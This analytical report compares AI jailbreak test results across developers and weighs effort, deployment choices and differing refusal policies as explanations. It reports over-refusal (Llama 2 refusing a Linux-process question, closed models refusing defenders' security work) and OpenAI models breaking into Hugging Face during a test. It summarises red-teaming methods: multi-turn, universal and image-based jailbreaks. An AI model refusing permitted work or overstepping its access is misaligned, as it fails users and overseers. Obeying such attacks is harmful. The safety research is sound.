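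The gaps are smaller in Cisco's comparison, where every model was open-weight. Chang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often against DeepSeek V3.1 than against the smaller version of gpt-oss, by 12 percentage points with single messages and 40 points in conversations. DeepSeek's rate was two or three times as high, compared with a twelvefold difference in CAISI's jailbreak results. The two tests used different attacks, so the absence of closed models may not explain all of the change.

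gpt-oss is not especially safe either. Hartford calls the larger version "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no test result. Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* provides better evidence, covering the original gpt-oss models and versions that OpenAI adapted for classifying content. Cisco concluded that none of them gives adequate protection on its own, especially in conversation.

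### Whether the country explains the difference

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. All three companies work under the same government, and CAISI ran their models in the same way, as bare weights, so something about the individual developer or model must account for the difference. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion readers might draw from the 2025 release, that American developers make safe models and Chinese developers do not.

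Cisco's results point the same way when one groups them by country. These are the average attack success rates for the American and Chinese models in that test:

| Group | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American (Gemma, gpt-oss, Phi-4, Llama) | 11.2% | 51.7% |
| Chinese (GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen) | 12.7% | 71.4% |

Chinese and American models scored nearly the same on single messages. In conversations, the Chinese models did about 20 points worse, but the best and worst American models, Gemma and Llama, were 61 points apart. Without the very small Gemma model, the gap between the countries falls to 11 points. GLM-4.5-Air, an earlier Z.ai model, did better than both Phi-4 and Llama. Seven models are too few to rule out a national difference, but a model's country was clearly a poor guide to its score.

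Chinese developers may still pay less attention to biological and cyber risks in particular. GLM-5.2 answered more biology questions than the American models, and it also helped with exploits. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. But the American models in the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests were all closed, so the pattern could equally be one of open-weight models in general. Settling this would require running the same tests on an American open-weight model.

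Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, makes the company's safety record harder to assess. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai said it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

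Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against "safeguarded Claude models". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and compared an open-weight model with its own protected systems, so its comparison has much the same weakness as CAISI's. The high success rate is still a poor result for a developer that had just delayed a release to work on safety. Part of the reason may be that screening and monitoring usually run outside the model, so they would not come with the downloaded weights.

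## The view that test results reveal developer effort

The best reason to treat test results as a sign of effort is that people who have seen developers' safety work up close treat them that way. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on effort and resources. It helps companies fix the weaknesses it finds, so its staff know something about what a company added between tests. Cisco and Giskard, which both sell AI security products, have reached similar conclusions with much less inside knowledge.

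The institute's case is fairly strong for closed systems but harder to apply to open-weight models. Google's results also seriously complicate ranking developers by effort.

### The institute's evidence

The institute has found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many different harmful requests, for every system it has tested. It therefore compares systems by how long its experts needed to find one. The attack must also produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

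In a comparison of two leading systems, experts broke the earlier one in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required them to develop a new attack.

Perhaps the later system was simply more capable, and so better at noticing when someone was trying to trick it. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, recalls that people once expected smarter models to become safer in this way. The weak link that the institute found between ability and resistance (R² = 0.097) counts against this. It measured ability with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the figure corresponds to a correlation of

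r = √0.097 ≈ 0.31.

Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, which covers more than 50 models, gives an R² of 0.30 between a model's safety score and its rating in LM Arena, where users compare two models' answers. A link this weak between ability and safety can't easily explain a fortyfold increase in attack time. However, the safety score also covers bias and false statements, so the R² is not directly comparable with the increase in attack time, and ability may matter more than the R² suggests.

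The most convincing evidence comes from a single model. Davies reports that the institute needed about five hours to jailbreak it on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The model's size, release date and developer cannot explain the difference because they were the same in both cases. Davies attributes the difference to work the company did specifically on those biological requests. The subject may also have contributed, because the institute notes that some kinds of misuse are easier to block when few people have a harmless reason to ask.

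This comparison supports the idea that effort makes models safer, but it also shows that a test could easily mislead someone about a developer. A tester would think the company had worked hard on safety after asking only about biology, but that it had done very little after asking only about other subjects.

The institute found large differences between companies too. On biological misuse, recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. It says such differences are "usually" due to company effort and to decisions about which systems get the best defences. But it also says its report is not meant to compare developers, and because it does not name the systems, outsiders have to trust its judgement about the cause.

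### Known defences that some developers did not use

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI made a related argument based on the cost of an attack instead of the time it takes. Its researchers built a program that combines known jailbreak components in many ways, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four closed models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

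Finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked in every subject area, cost $58 for Grok 4.5, from the American developer xAI, and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the same program would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

FAR.AI also points out that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already use published defences against it. That rules out the explanation that nobody knew how to do better. FAR.AI concludes that security is now "a choice, not a limit of technology", and credits the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. It doesn't say how much xAI or Google invested. A developer might also know about a defence but leave it out because it blocks too many legitimate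 users.

### Giskard's comparison of providers

Giskard's Phare benchmark tests models in English, French and Spanish. In December 2025, its second version added a jailbreak test that uses well-documented attacks. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of these attacks. All of Google's models except Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted fewer than half, and some resisted as few as 27%.

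Berenstein finds no meaningful link between model size and jailbreak resistance, and concludes that safety "requires dedicated investment and engineering". But Berenstein has no separate information about what any company invested, and infers Anthropic's investment only from its good results, then uses that investment to explain them.

The conclusion may still be right about Anthropic. Its models also did well in FAR.AI's test and against the rewriting attacker in *aiXamine*, and one would expect such consistent results from a company that works hard on safety. But Anthropic does not release open-weight models, so its results provide little evidence about the five families.

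Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public investment bank Bpifrance help to fund the Phare benchmark. In *Phare* (2025), the paper that introduced it, Giskard's researchers thank Elie Bursztein of Google DeepMind for technical guidance and for developing the software they used to run their tests. The funding seems unlikely to have biased the jailbreak results in Google's favor, because those results are so bad for Google.

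### Cisco's inference from developers' documents

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the 67-point gap between Gemma-3-1B and Mistral Large 2 in Cisco's November 2025 conversations to "alignment strategies and lab priorities". They conclude that the results reflect which companies invested in safety training that holds up through a conversation, and give Gemma as the example. In their view, Mistral, Meta and Alibaba released highly capable models and expected deployers to add safeguards.

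They based this partly on what the developers had written about their models:

- Google described "rigorous safety protocols" and a "low risk level" for misuse.
- Meta wrote that developers are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case".
- Mistral acknowledged that Large 2 "does not have any moderation mechanisms".
- Alibaba did not discuss safety or security in its technical report, which Chang and colleagues took as a sign that it gave them less emphasis.

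These documents make Cisco's argument stronger than Giskard's because they are evidence from outside the test. They also fit the scores fairly well. Chang and colleagues list Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral as the developers whose technical reports did not acknowledge safety or security. Conversational attacks succeeded against those three companies' models 86% of the time on average, compared with 51% for the other five.

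Meta is the exception, because it had described steps to make harmful retraining of its model less likely, yet Llama had a higher ASR than DeepSeek's model. The comparison also covers only eight developers, with one model each, so a single unusual model can change the overall pattern a lot. The quotations show what companies wanted to emphasise, but not how many people worked on safety or for how long.

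### Why closed systems are a poor guide to open weights

Only one of the changes behind the progress the institute saw, better safety training, comes with a downloaded model. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Quick repairs and live monitoring, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, depend on the company that hosts the model.

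Davies's first example of the investment that made systems harder to break is separate classifiers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's technical report on its July test, likewise recommends that developers expand their layered defences, in which each safeguard can catch what the others miss. Much of the seven hours may therefore have gone into getting past defences that an open-weight model can't have.

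So a company could spend as much on an open-weight model as Anthropic spends on Claude and still get a much worse result. The institute has seen less progress with open-weight models, even in academic experiments, and the summary of Davies's talk describes them as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Part of that difference exists because an attacker can alter the weights directly, which Cisco's testers did not do. But if the same effort produces less protection in an open-weight model, differences in effort will lead to smaller differences in scores, and other causes will explain more of any remaining gap.

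When testers prompt a model without any outer defences, its score might be a fairly direct measure of how well the developer did its safety training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did far better in Cisco's test conversations than the DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, which shows that training can achieve quite a lot on its own. Poor safety training is therefore a plausible explanation for the other four results, but the results don't show whether the developers did little of it, did it badly or were aiming for something else.

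### Google's contradictory results

Google is Cisco's best example of a company that invested in safety, but its models rank near the bottom in Giskard's jailbreak test. This is partly because Cisco and Giskard tested different models. Cisco tested only Gemma-3-1B, while Giskard's *Phare LLM Benchmark* mostly covers Gemini, Google's closed line. The July 2025 leaderboard lists Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and one open-weight Google model, Gemma 3 27B. The December version also covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

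But Gemma probably did badly in Phare too. Berenstein's statement about scores below 50% applies to every Google model except Gemini 3.0 Pro, so it includes Gemma 3 27B if Giskard kept that model in the expanded test. A low score would fit *TukaBench*, where Gemma 3 27B had the highest ASR of the open-weight models in English. In its *Gemma 3 12B Risk Report*, the security company Lakera gave that mid-sized model a risk score of 84, where 100 means that every attack succeeded. Lakera simulates attacks on AI applications, so its score is not directly comparable with Cisco's, but it is another reason not to treat Gemma-3-1B as typical of the family.

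Google's ranking also depends on which Phare results one uses. In July 2025, before Giskard had published any jailbreak results, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first of 17 models, with an overall score of 92%. Anthropic's three models ranked sixth, seventh and eleventh. Anyone who treated that leaderboard as a measure of safety effort would have put Google ahead of Anthropic, but the jailbreak results published five months later favored Anthropic.

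If effort were a stable trait of a developer, and test scores measured it, a company's models should do about equally well across tests. Anthropic's models roughly fit this pattern, but Google's don't.

Gemma-3-1B's good result seems more likely to have something to do with its small size than with extra effort by Google. Berenstein suspects that some small models resist jailbreaks only because they fail to understand them. Effort could also vary from model to model, which the institute allows for when it mentions companies' decisions about where to use their best safeguards. But that would mean Google did more to protect a 1-billion-parameter model than its flagship, Gemini. This is conceivable, because Google can put filters around Gemini but not around a downloaded Gemma. However, FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for less than $300 in its test, so any such filters didn't help much.

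### The same weakness in closed models

In May 2026 two of the Cisco researchers published a similar test of closed models. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and made an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks on each, mainly with the same five strategies as before. Some of the results were:

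| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

The weakest closed models did about as badly in conversations as Llama and Mistral had in November. In a blog post about the study, Cisco calls multi-turn weakness a structural property of current leading models, "not an artifact of open-weight alignment choices". Cisco also rules out a focus on capability as the cause, which is hard to reconcile with its November report, where it blamed that focus for the poor results of Llama and Qwen.

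A "structural" weakness is a reasonable explanation of why no model stopped every attack, but it can't explain why attacks succeeded eleven times as often against one model as against another, because all the models would share it. The claim that conversations are harder to defend than single messages also has exceptions, since all three Amazon models did better in conversations. In the full study, Conley and Chang describe their approach as "comparative rather than causal", which fits what they can show better than "structural" does.

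The Google result is stronger evidence against the November inference. Gemini 3 Pro's ASR rose by 55 points between single messages and conversations, the largest increase of any model in the study. In November, Cisco suggested that Google's emphasis on safety might explain why Gemma's ASR rose by only 11 points. Cisco's May post still says that models with wide gaps tended to come from companies that publicly emphasise capability, and those with narrow gaps from companies that emphasise safety. Gemini 3 Pro fits this pattern poorly, and the post doesn't explain how Cisco classified the companies.

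The gap between a model's results on single messages and in conversations is a strange measure of safety, because a developer could narrow it by making the model worse at refusing simple requests. Nova Lite did much better in conversations than on single messages, partly because it failed on 64% of the single messages.

Models from the same company also differed a lot. Attacks in conversation succeeded twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against its smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, which both had an ASR of about 12%. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), from another security company, F5 Labs, placed GPT-5.4 Mini above OpenAI's larger and newer GPT-5.5 in one of its July 2026 security rankings. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B also ranked above GPT-5.5, but that is not enough to conclude that Alibaba puts more effort into safety than OpenAI does.

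### One setting and 45 percentage points

Grok 4.1 Fast can answer directly or reason first. Conley and Chang tested both settings with the same prompts and procedure, and attacks in conversation succeeded 88% of the time without reasoning and 43% with it. Changing the setting can't have changed xAI's safety effort, yet the 45-point difference is as large as the one between Mistral Large 2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air in Cisco's November test.

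Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek V3.1, both in the earlier test, also have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, but Chang and colleagues don't state which mode they used. If reasoning helped these models as much as it helped Grok, the choice of mode could have moved Qwen from near the bottom of the table to the middle.

Reasoning might not have helped at all, though. Berenstein found no overall safety advantage for reasoning models, and Mistral's were worse than its ordinary models at avoiding harmful advice. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, the DeepSeek model optimised for long reasoning was much easier to jailbreak than the standard version. The effect of reasoning probably depends on whether the developer trained the model to use it to recognise harmful requests, and that training is a form of safety effort.

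Someone who reads scores as a sign of effort could also object that xAI chose to offer the weaker mode. That criticism is fair, but a company can offer a weaker mode to give users faster or cheaper answers, whether it has done a lot of safety work or very little.

### How much of the inference survives

Cisco's May study makes it hard to treat a developer's wealth as a guide to the safety of its models. Google, Amazon and xAI can all afford extensive safety training, but attack success rates against their models in conversations ranged from 8% to 88%. If effort explains these differences, it must be effort spent on the particular model and kind of attack. This agrees with the institute's finding that one model can be well defended on biology and poorly defended on almost everything else.

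Google may therefore have trained Gemma-3-1B well for conversations, but Cisco's result is not good evidence that Google invests more in safety than its competitors. The claim about Alibaba is also weak, because it is based on what a technical report left out and on one model whose mode is unknown.

Low effort remains a plausible explanation for the poor results of Mistral's older models in several tests, since the models came with an admission that they had no moderation mechanisms. But that admission, like Meta's remark about the driver's seat, may instead describe a decision about who should add the safeguards.

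## The view that Mistral and Meta chose to leave moderation to deployers

Leaving moderation to deployers could be a sensible policy, because deployers know what their products are for. Mistral's and Meta's releases, and their timing, are some evidence that the companies chose this policy deliberately, but this evidence is stronger for Meta than for Mistral's early models.

### Mistral 7B and the late notice

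Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, five months after its founding. It posted a torrent link to the model on Twitter. Torrents share files directly between users' computers, so the model was practically impossible to withdraw.

Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled a list of 178 questions with answers from Mistral's model. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* reported on the list and on the outlet's own trials. The model suggested ways to kill a spouse and described supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing. It also explained how to attack a woman in the street, but it refused some requests. When someone asked how to beat their wife, it declined and recommended a therapist. 404 Media uses the base model's name, but the answers probably came from the instruction-tuned version, since a base model would be unlikely to recommend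 a therapist.

These uneven refusals look accidental. Mistral trained the instruction-tuned version only on public collections of example conversations, some of which probably contained refusals that the model learned.

Röttger objected mostly to Mistral's silence, complaining in an email to 404 Media that the company had not "even mentioned" safety in public, so it had either run no safety tests or kept the results to itself. Röttger argued that if Mistral meant to release an "unmoderated" model, it should have said so explicitly from the start. Mistral was also presenting the model as an alternative to Llama 2, for which safety had been "a key design principle".

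Mistral soon became more explicit. Its release announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), now states that the instruction-tuned model "does not have any moderation mechanism". The announcement is dated 27 September, but 404 Media found from an archived copy that Mistral added the statement only after Röttger had posted about the model's answers. In December 2025, the model's page in Microsoft's online catalogue, Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v01*, still showed deployers almost the same notice.

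Mistral's notice would be better evidence that the company planned to leave moderation to deployers if it had been published with the model. Its wording doesn't suggest much of a plan either. Mistral called the model "a quick demonstration" and looked forward to working with the community on ways to make it respect guardrails, which makes guardrails sound like unfinished work. But in its launch material, Mistral praised community development as the best way to fight "censorship and bias", so the company already disliked central control over what models may say.

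### A safety prompt that deployers could switch on

In *Mistral 7B*, Mistral's paper on the model, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues recommend an optional system prompt for deployers, four short sentences long, that tells the model to be helpful and to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. With the prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test. They don't describe the requests in detail or mention any jailbreaks among them, so the result may not hold against someone trying to get around the prompt.

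They also don't give the refusal rate without the prompt, which one would need to judge the model's default behaviour. It was presumably well below 100%, or the prompt would have been pointless. As a rough guide, Mistral 7B gave at least partly harmful responses to 46% of direct requests in a later test by Niloy and Rahaman. Their test used different requests and perhaps a later version of the model, so the two results aren't a proper before-and-after comparison.

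A system prompt doesn't change a model's parameters. Mistral 7B must therefore already have been able to recognise the 175 requests as harmful and decline them. A second test in the paper supports this. Jiang and colleagues asked the model to classify prompts and answers as acceptable or not, using a set balanced between ordinary and adversarial examples. They report a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6%, counting acceptable prompts as the positives. Suppose the set had 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable prompts. Then the model would have passed

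95.6 acceptable prompts, and 95.6 / 0.994 ≈ 96.2 prompts in total,

so only about 0.6 of the 100 unacceptable ones would have got through. By Mistral's own measurements, the model could tell harmful requests from harmless ones very well. It just didn't act on this consistently unless a deployer asked it to.

Mistral had a reason to leave the prompt off. On MT-Bench, which rates the quality of a model's answers out of 10, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.84 without a system prompt and 6.58 with Mistral's safety prompt. The difference is about three times the expected random variation between runs. Mistral could advertise that its model beat Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which is nearly twice as large and had an official score of 6.65, but the two were roughly tied when the safety prompt was on.

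Jiang and colleagues were also worried about over-refusal. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 2 how to kill a Linux process, or stop a running program. With each company's safety prompt on, Mistral 7B explained the command and Llama 2 refused on ethical grounds. Without the prompts, both answered. Mistral picked this one example, but it shows what the company thought was wrong with stricter defaults.

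Writing four sentences takes almost no effort. If those sentences really can make a model that answers many harmful requests refuse nearly all of them, a low refusal rate on plain requests is poor evidence of how much work the developer did. It may only show which default settings the developer chose.

### Moderation as a separate product

Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, carried nearly the same notice as Mistral 7B. It later had the highest attack success rates of any model in Cisco's comparison.

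In November 2024 Mistral launched a moderation service that it was already using in its own chatbot, Le Chat. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) calls "system level guardrails" critical to protecting the products that other companies build on its models. The service is a classifier, trained specifically on 11 languages, that sorts text into nine categories of undesirable content, including unqualified advice and personal information. Mistral therefore moderated its own product while releasing weights without moderation, as one would expect from a developer that thinks moderation belongs in the product and not in the model.

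By mid-2025, Mistral said in its documentation that it had not tuned its open models for safety because it wanted to "empower users to test and refine moderation based on their use cases". It referred anyone who wanted "safer models" to a tutorial on adding guardrails. In 2023, Mistral had treated guardrails as something still to be built. The later explanation may be sincere, but Mistral had been releasing models without safety tuning for some time before giving it.

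The moderation service had an obvious gap. It ran on Mistral's servers, so a hospital that had downloaded a model to keep its data private would have had to send the text to Mistral for checking. In August 2026 Mistral filled the gap with Shieldstral, a guard model that anyone can download and run on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card. As Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains, the deployer writes a rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. Shieldstral then produces a raw score for each of the two answers and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

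score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the raw scores were 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the result would be about 0.88. Each deployer can choose its own cut-off. A children's app might block everything above 0.2, while a tool for security researchers might block only what scores above 0.95. With most older guard models, deployers had to retrain the model to change the rules.

### Enkrypt AI's test of the Pixtral models

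The best-known criticism of Mistral's approach came in May 2025 from Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells AI safety and compliance products. Its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large, two Mistral models that accept images as well as text. The company wrote 500 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It turned each prompt into a combination of image and text meant to get past the models' defences, and had people help review the answers.

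On average, 68% of the prompts produced harmful content, and 90% of the weapons prompts did. Enkrypt AI also found the Pixtral models 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text about child exploitation. For weapons, it gives two ratios, 18 and 40, without explaining why they differ.

Like CAISI's ratio for hijacked agents, these ratios depend heavily on the smaller failure rate, which here is the competitors'. If Pixtral failed on 90% of the 200 weapons prompts, a ratio of 18 means that the competitors failed on 5%, or 10 prompts, and a ratio of 40 means that they failed on only four or five. If the 68% is an average over all 700 prompts, Pixtral must also have failed on about 59% of the 500 prompts about children, so the ratio of 60 means that the competitors failed on roughly 1%, or five prompts. Pixtral's own failure rates are very high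 and don't depend on such small counts.

Enkrypt AI benefits commercially from alarming results. Its *Read the latest press release* (2025) advises companies to set up guardrails and real-time monitoring, which is roughly what Enkrypt AI sells. The company published almost none of the prompts or answers, understandably given the subject, so outsiders have to trust its judgement about what counted as harmful.

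Enkrypt AI accessed the models through hosted services instead of downloading them, which matters for the argument about deployers. It used Pixtral Large through Amazon's Bedrock service and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform, as Euronews (2025) also reported. Mistral had launched its moderation service six months earlier, so either it did not apply the service to Pixtral 12B by default or the service missed a lot of the harmful text. Mistral would probably answer that customers of its platform are deployers too and can switch moderation on. But Mistral was running Pixtral 12B itself and could have filtered the most extreme content without restricting anyone who had downloaded the weights.

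A Mistral spokesperson quoted in *Multimodal AI poses new safety risks, creates CSEM and weapons info* said the company has "a zero tolerance policy on child safety", and Mistral does not claim that this kind of content is a matter for deployers to decide. In 2024 it had also made child safety commitments with Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. Thorn told Euronews that it was not then working with Mistral on attack testing, though the two were in discussions. The Pixtral results therefore seem to reflect a failure to carry out Mistral's policy more than the policy itself.

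### Built-in guardrails in Mistral Large 4

Mistral had once advertised models as not tuned for safety, but its position had changed by October 2026. When it released the weights of Mistral Large 4, it praised the model's "built-in guardrails" for distinguishing defensive security work from malicious requests. In Mistral's own test, Large 4 refused 97% of cyberattack requests, compared with 94% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and 87% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

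Mistral still wants deployers to make many of the moderation decisions. *Introducing Mistral Large 4* says that "provider-level refusals" can block legitimate security research, and promises that organisations can do advanced security work "under their own policies". Mistral also planned to give cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with "reduced moderation" to test in the weeks before it released the weights. Developers of closed models treat trusted customers in a similar way, but this approach stops working once the weights are public, because everyone then has the same model.

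Large 4 shows that Mistral can train a model to refuse when it wants to. That makes it more likely that the earlier models reflected the company's priorities, though Mistral also had far more money and staff in 2026 than in 2023. It is still unclear whether Large 4 would do better than Pixtral on the subjects Enkrypt AI tested.

### Meta's division of the work

Cisco's researchers grouped Meta with Mistral partly because of Meta's phrase about the "driver seat". Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* for Llama 3 uses the phrase for a division of labour in which Meta supplies the model as the "foundational piece" of a larger system, and the developer of that system (the deployer) designs the rest around its own goals. Meta repeated this for Llama 3.1, which came with a "default safety configuration" that deployers could change to suit their product.

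Meta gave deployers safety tools much sooner than Mistral did. It released updated versions of its guard model, Llama Guard, with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. It also offered Prompt Guard, which detects attempts to override a model's instructions, and Code Shield, which detects insecure code. According to ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 model card*, Meta made deployers of Llama 4 responsible for their own safety testing and tuning.

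Llama's safety training makes it refuse most plainly harmful requests even when the deployer adds no moderation. In Niloy and Rahaman's test, the Llama models rarely gave harmful responses to direct requests, unlike Mistral 7B.

But the default training did not resist persistent attacks well, since Llama 3.3 did almost as badly as Mistral Large 2 in Cisco's conversations. Meta may have expected deployers to deal with persistent attackers, or its training may have worked less well than it intended. The "driver seat" passage fits both explanations. Meta has since moved towards stronger defaults with Muse Spark Open, as Mistral has with Large 4.

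### Why one default might not suit everyone

The argument for leaving moderation to deployers is that a deployer knows whether its users are teenagers, nurses or security engineers and can set rules to suit them, while a developer that releases weights doesn't know who will use the models. In its announcement of Shieldstral, Mistral AI argues that the same content can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity research and harmful on a mental-health platform, so there is no single "correct" set of harm categories to train into a model.

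Security defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, which means doing much of what an attacker would do. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82% on a test in which a model reproduces a known flaw and then repairs it. It also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, who co-wrote the Mistral 7B paper, makes the same general point that closed models may turn defenders away because their work resembles an attack.

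This argument works for requests that have both honest and malicious uses, but not for requests that have no honest use. No ordinary product needs a model that will write instructions for grooming a child, so training a model to refuse them takes nothing away from legitimate deployers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) suggests that there is enough agreement about such cases to build a test on them. It describes a safety index, launched in December 2026, that covers only harms that are "near universally condemned" and leaves out areas that depend on judgement or context. If Mistral's low default had come only from respect for deployers' differing needs, its models should have done badly on contested subjects and well on the harms in this index.

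### Deployers who add nothing

Critics reply that many deployers will not add moderation, which nothing obliges them to do. Mistral says the licence for Mistral 7B lets people use the model "without restrictions". Where developers do set rules, they usually can't enforce them. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, makes this criticism of open models in general, saying that developers and platforms often rely on licences and policies with no way to punish violations.

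There seems to be little data on how many deployers add a guard model or a safety prompt, so the word "many" is partly a guess, though a reasonable one for hobbyists and small companies, who may never read the model card. The Pixtral test also shows that harmful text could get through on platforms run by Amazon and Mistral itself, which have far more money and expertise than most deployers.

A malicious user who downloads a model is also its deployer and has no reason to add a filter, so any moderation the developer left to deployers doesn't happen. Artificial Analysis simulates what such a "motivated actor" could do by running open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, but it tests closed models through their developers' own services. A model that refuses by default would stop people who lack the skill or patience to train the refusals away, though supporters of Mistral's approach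 can correctly answer that a determined person could still do so.

Deployers also notice immediately when a model's defaults are too strict, because the product stops working, and they can adjust the model or pick another. If the defaults are too permissive, they may not notice until someone has misused the model. This is a good reason for models to refuse by default when a harm is severe and legitimate uses are rare, and to be more permissive about subjects such as security research, where refusals do more damage.

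### What a low default reveals about effort

Suppose a developer has firmly decided to leave moderation to deployers. It will release a model that refuses little whether it spends a great deal on safety elsewhere or nothing at all. In that case

P(low refusal rate | high total effort) ≈ P(low refusal rate | low total effort),

and the refusal rate tells outsiders almost nothing about the developer's total effort. It is still informative about effort on the model itself. When Mistral wrote that its models were "not tuned for safety", it more or less admitted to doing little safety training on them, whatever its reasons.

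Whether Mistral put its safety effort elsewhere depends on when it released the model. It had not yet published the safety prompt when it released Mistral 7B, and Mistral Large 2 came out about four months before the moderation service and more than two years before Shieldstral. These two models account for most of Mistral's poor results in outside tests. The other safety work for them was mostly a short prompt and some advice, so low effort is the more likely explanation. Mistral 7B is a slightly unusual case because Mistral put little work into any part of the instruction-tuned version, including safety.

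The claim that safety effort went into tools outside the model is more convincing for Mistral from late 2024 onwards, and for Meta throughout the Llama 3 period. By then, both companies were building safeguards that a test of the bare model can't detect. That doesn't prove the safeguards worked well or took much effort to build. Mistral's Shieldstral has only 3 billion parameters, and its main results so far come from the company's own benchmarks.

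Testers could check this view by attacking each model twice, once as downloaded and once with the safeguards its developer recommends. If Llama 3.3 with Llama Guard resisted the attacks in most of Cisco's conversations, the bare model's poor result would largely reflect Meta's choice of where to put its defences. If the attacks succeeded almost as often with Llama Guard, it would be hard to argue that Meta had done the work elsewhere. Mistral came closest to this comparison in its test with 175 requests, but it left out the result without the prompt.

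## Differences in what each developer wants its model to refuse

A developer can train its model carefully and still get a poor safety score if it wants the model to answer requests that a tester thinks it should refuse. The five developers mostly agree about the worst harms, such as child sexual abuse material, but they disagree about adult content and probably about how far to help with security work. These disagreements could explain much of the gap between some models on plain requests, but only a little of the gaps under strong attacks.

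### What the developers forbid

Developers often publish rules on how people may use their models. These rules bind users, so they are only indirect evidence of what a developer wants the model itself to refuse. The table below compares Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025).

| Subject | Meta (Llama 4) | Google (Gemma before version 4) | Mistral (its own platform) |
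| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child sexual abuse material | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Bans nuclear uses and uses that fall under US laws on biological and chemical weapons | Not named, but bans on crime and terrorist content would cover them | Bans "weapons development" |
| Adult sexual content | No general ban | Banned, except for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes | No general ban |
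| Politics | Bans disinformation | Bans content meant to misinform | Bans false information about political processes |
| Security work | Bans malicious code | Bans malware | Bans malware and exploiting vulnerabilities |
| Medical advice | Bans unlicensed practice | Bans unlicensed practice | Bans "any form of health-related guidance" without proper qualification |

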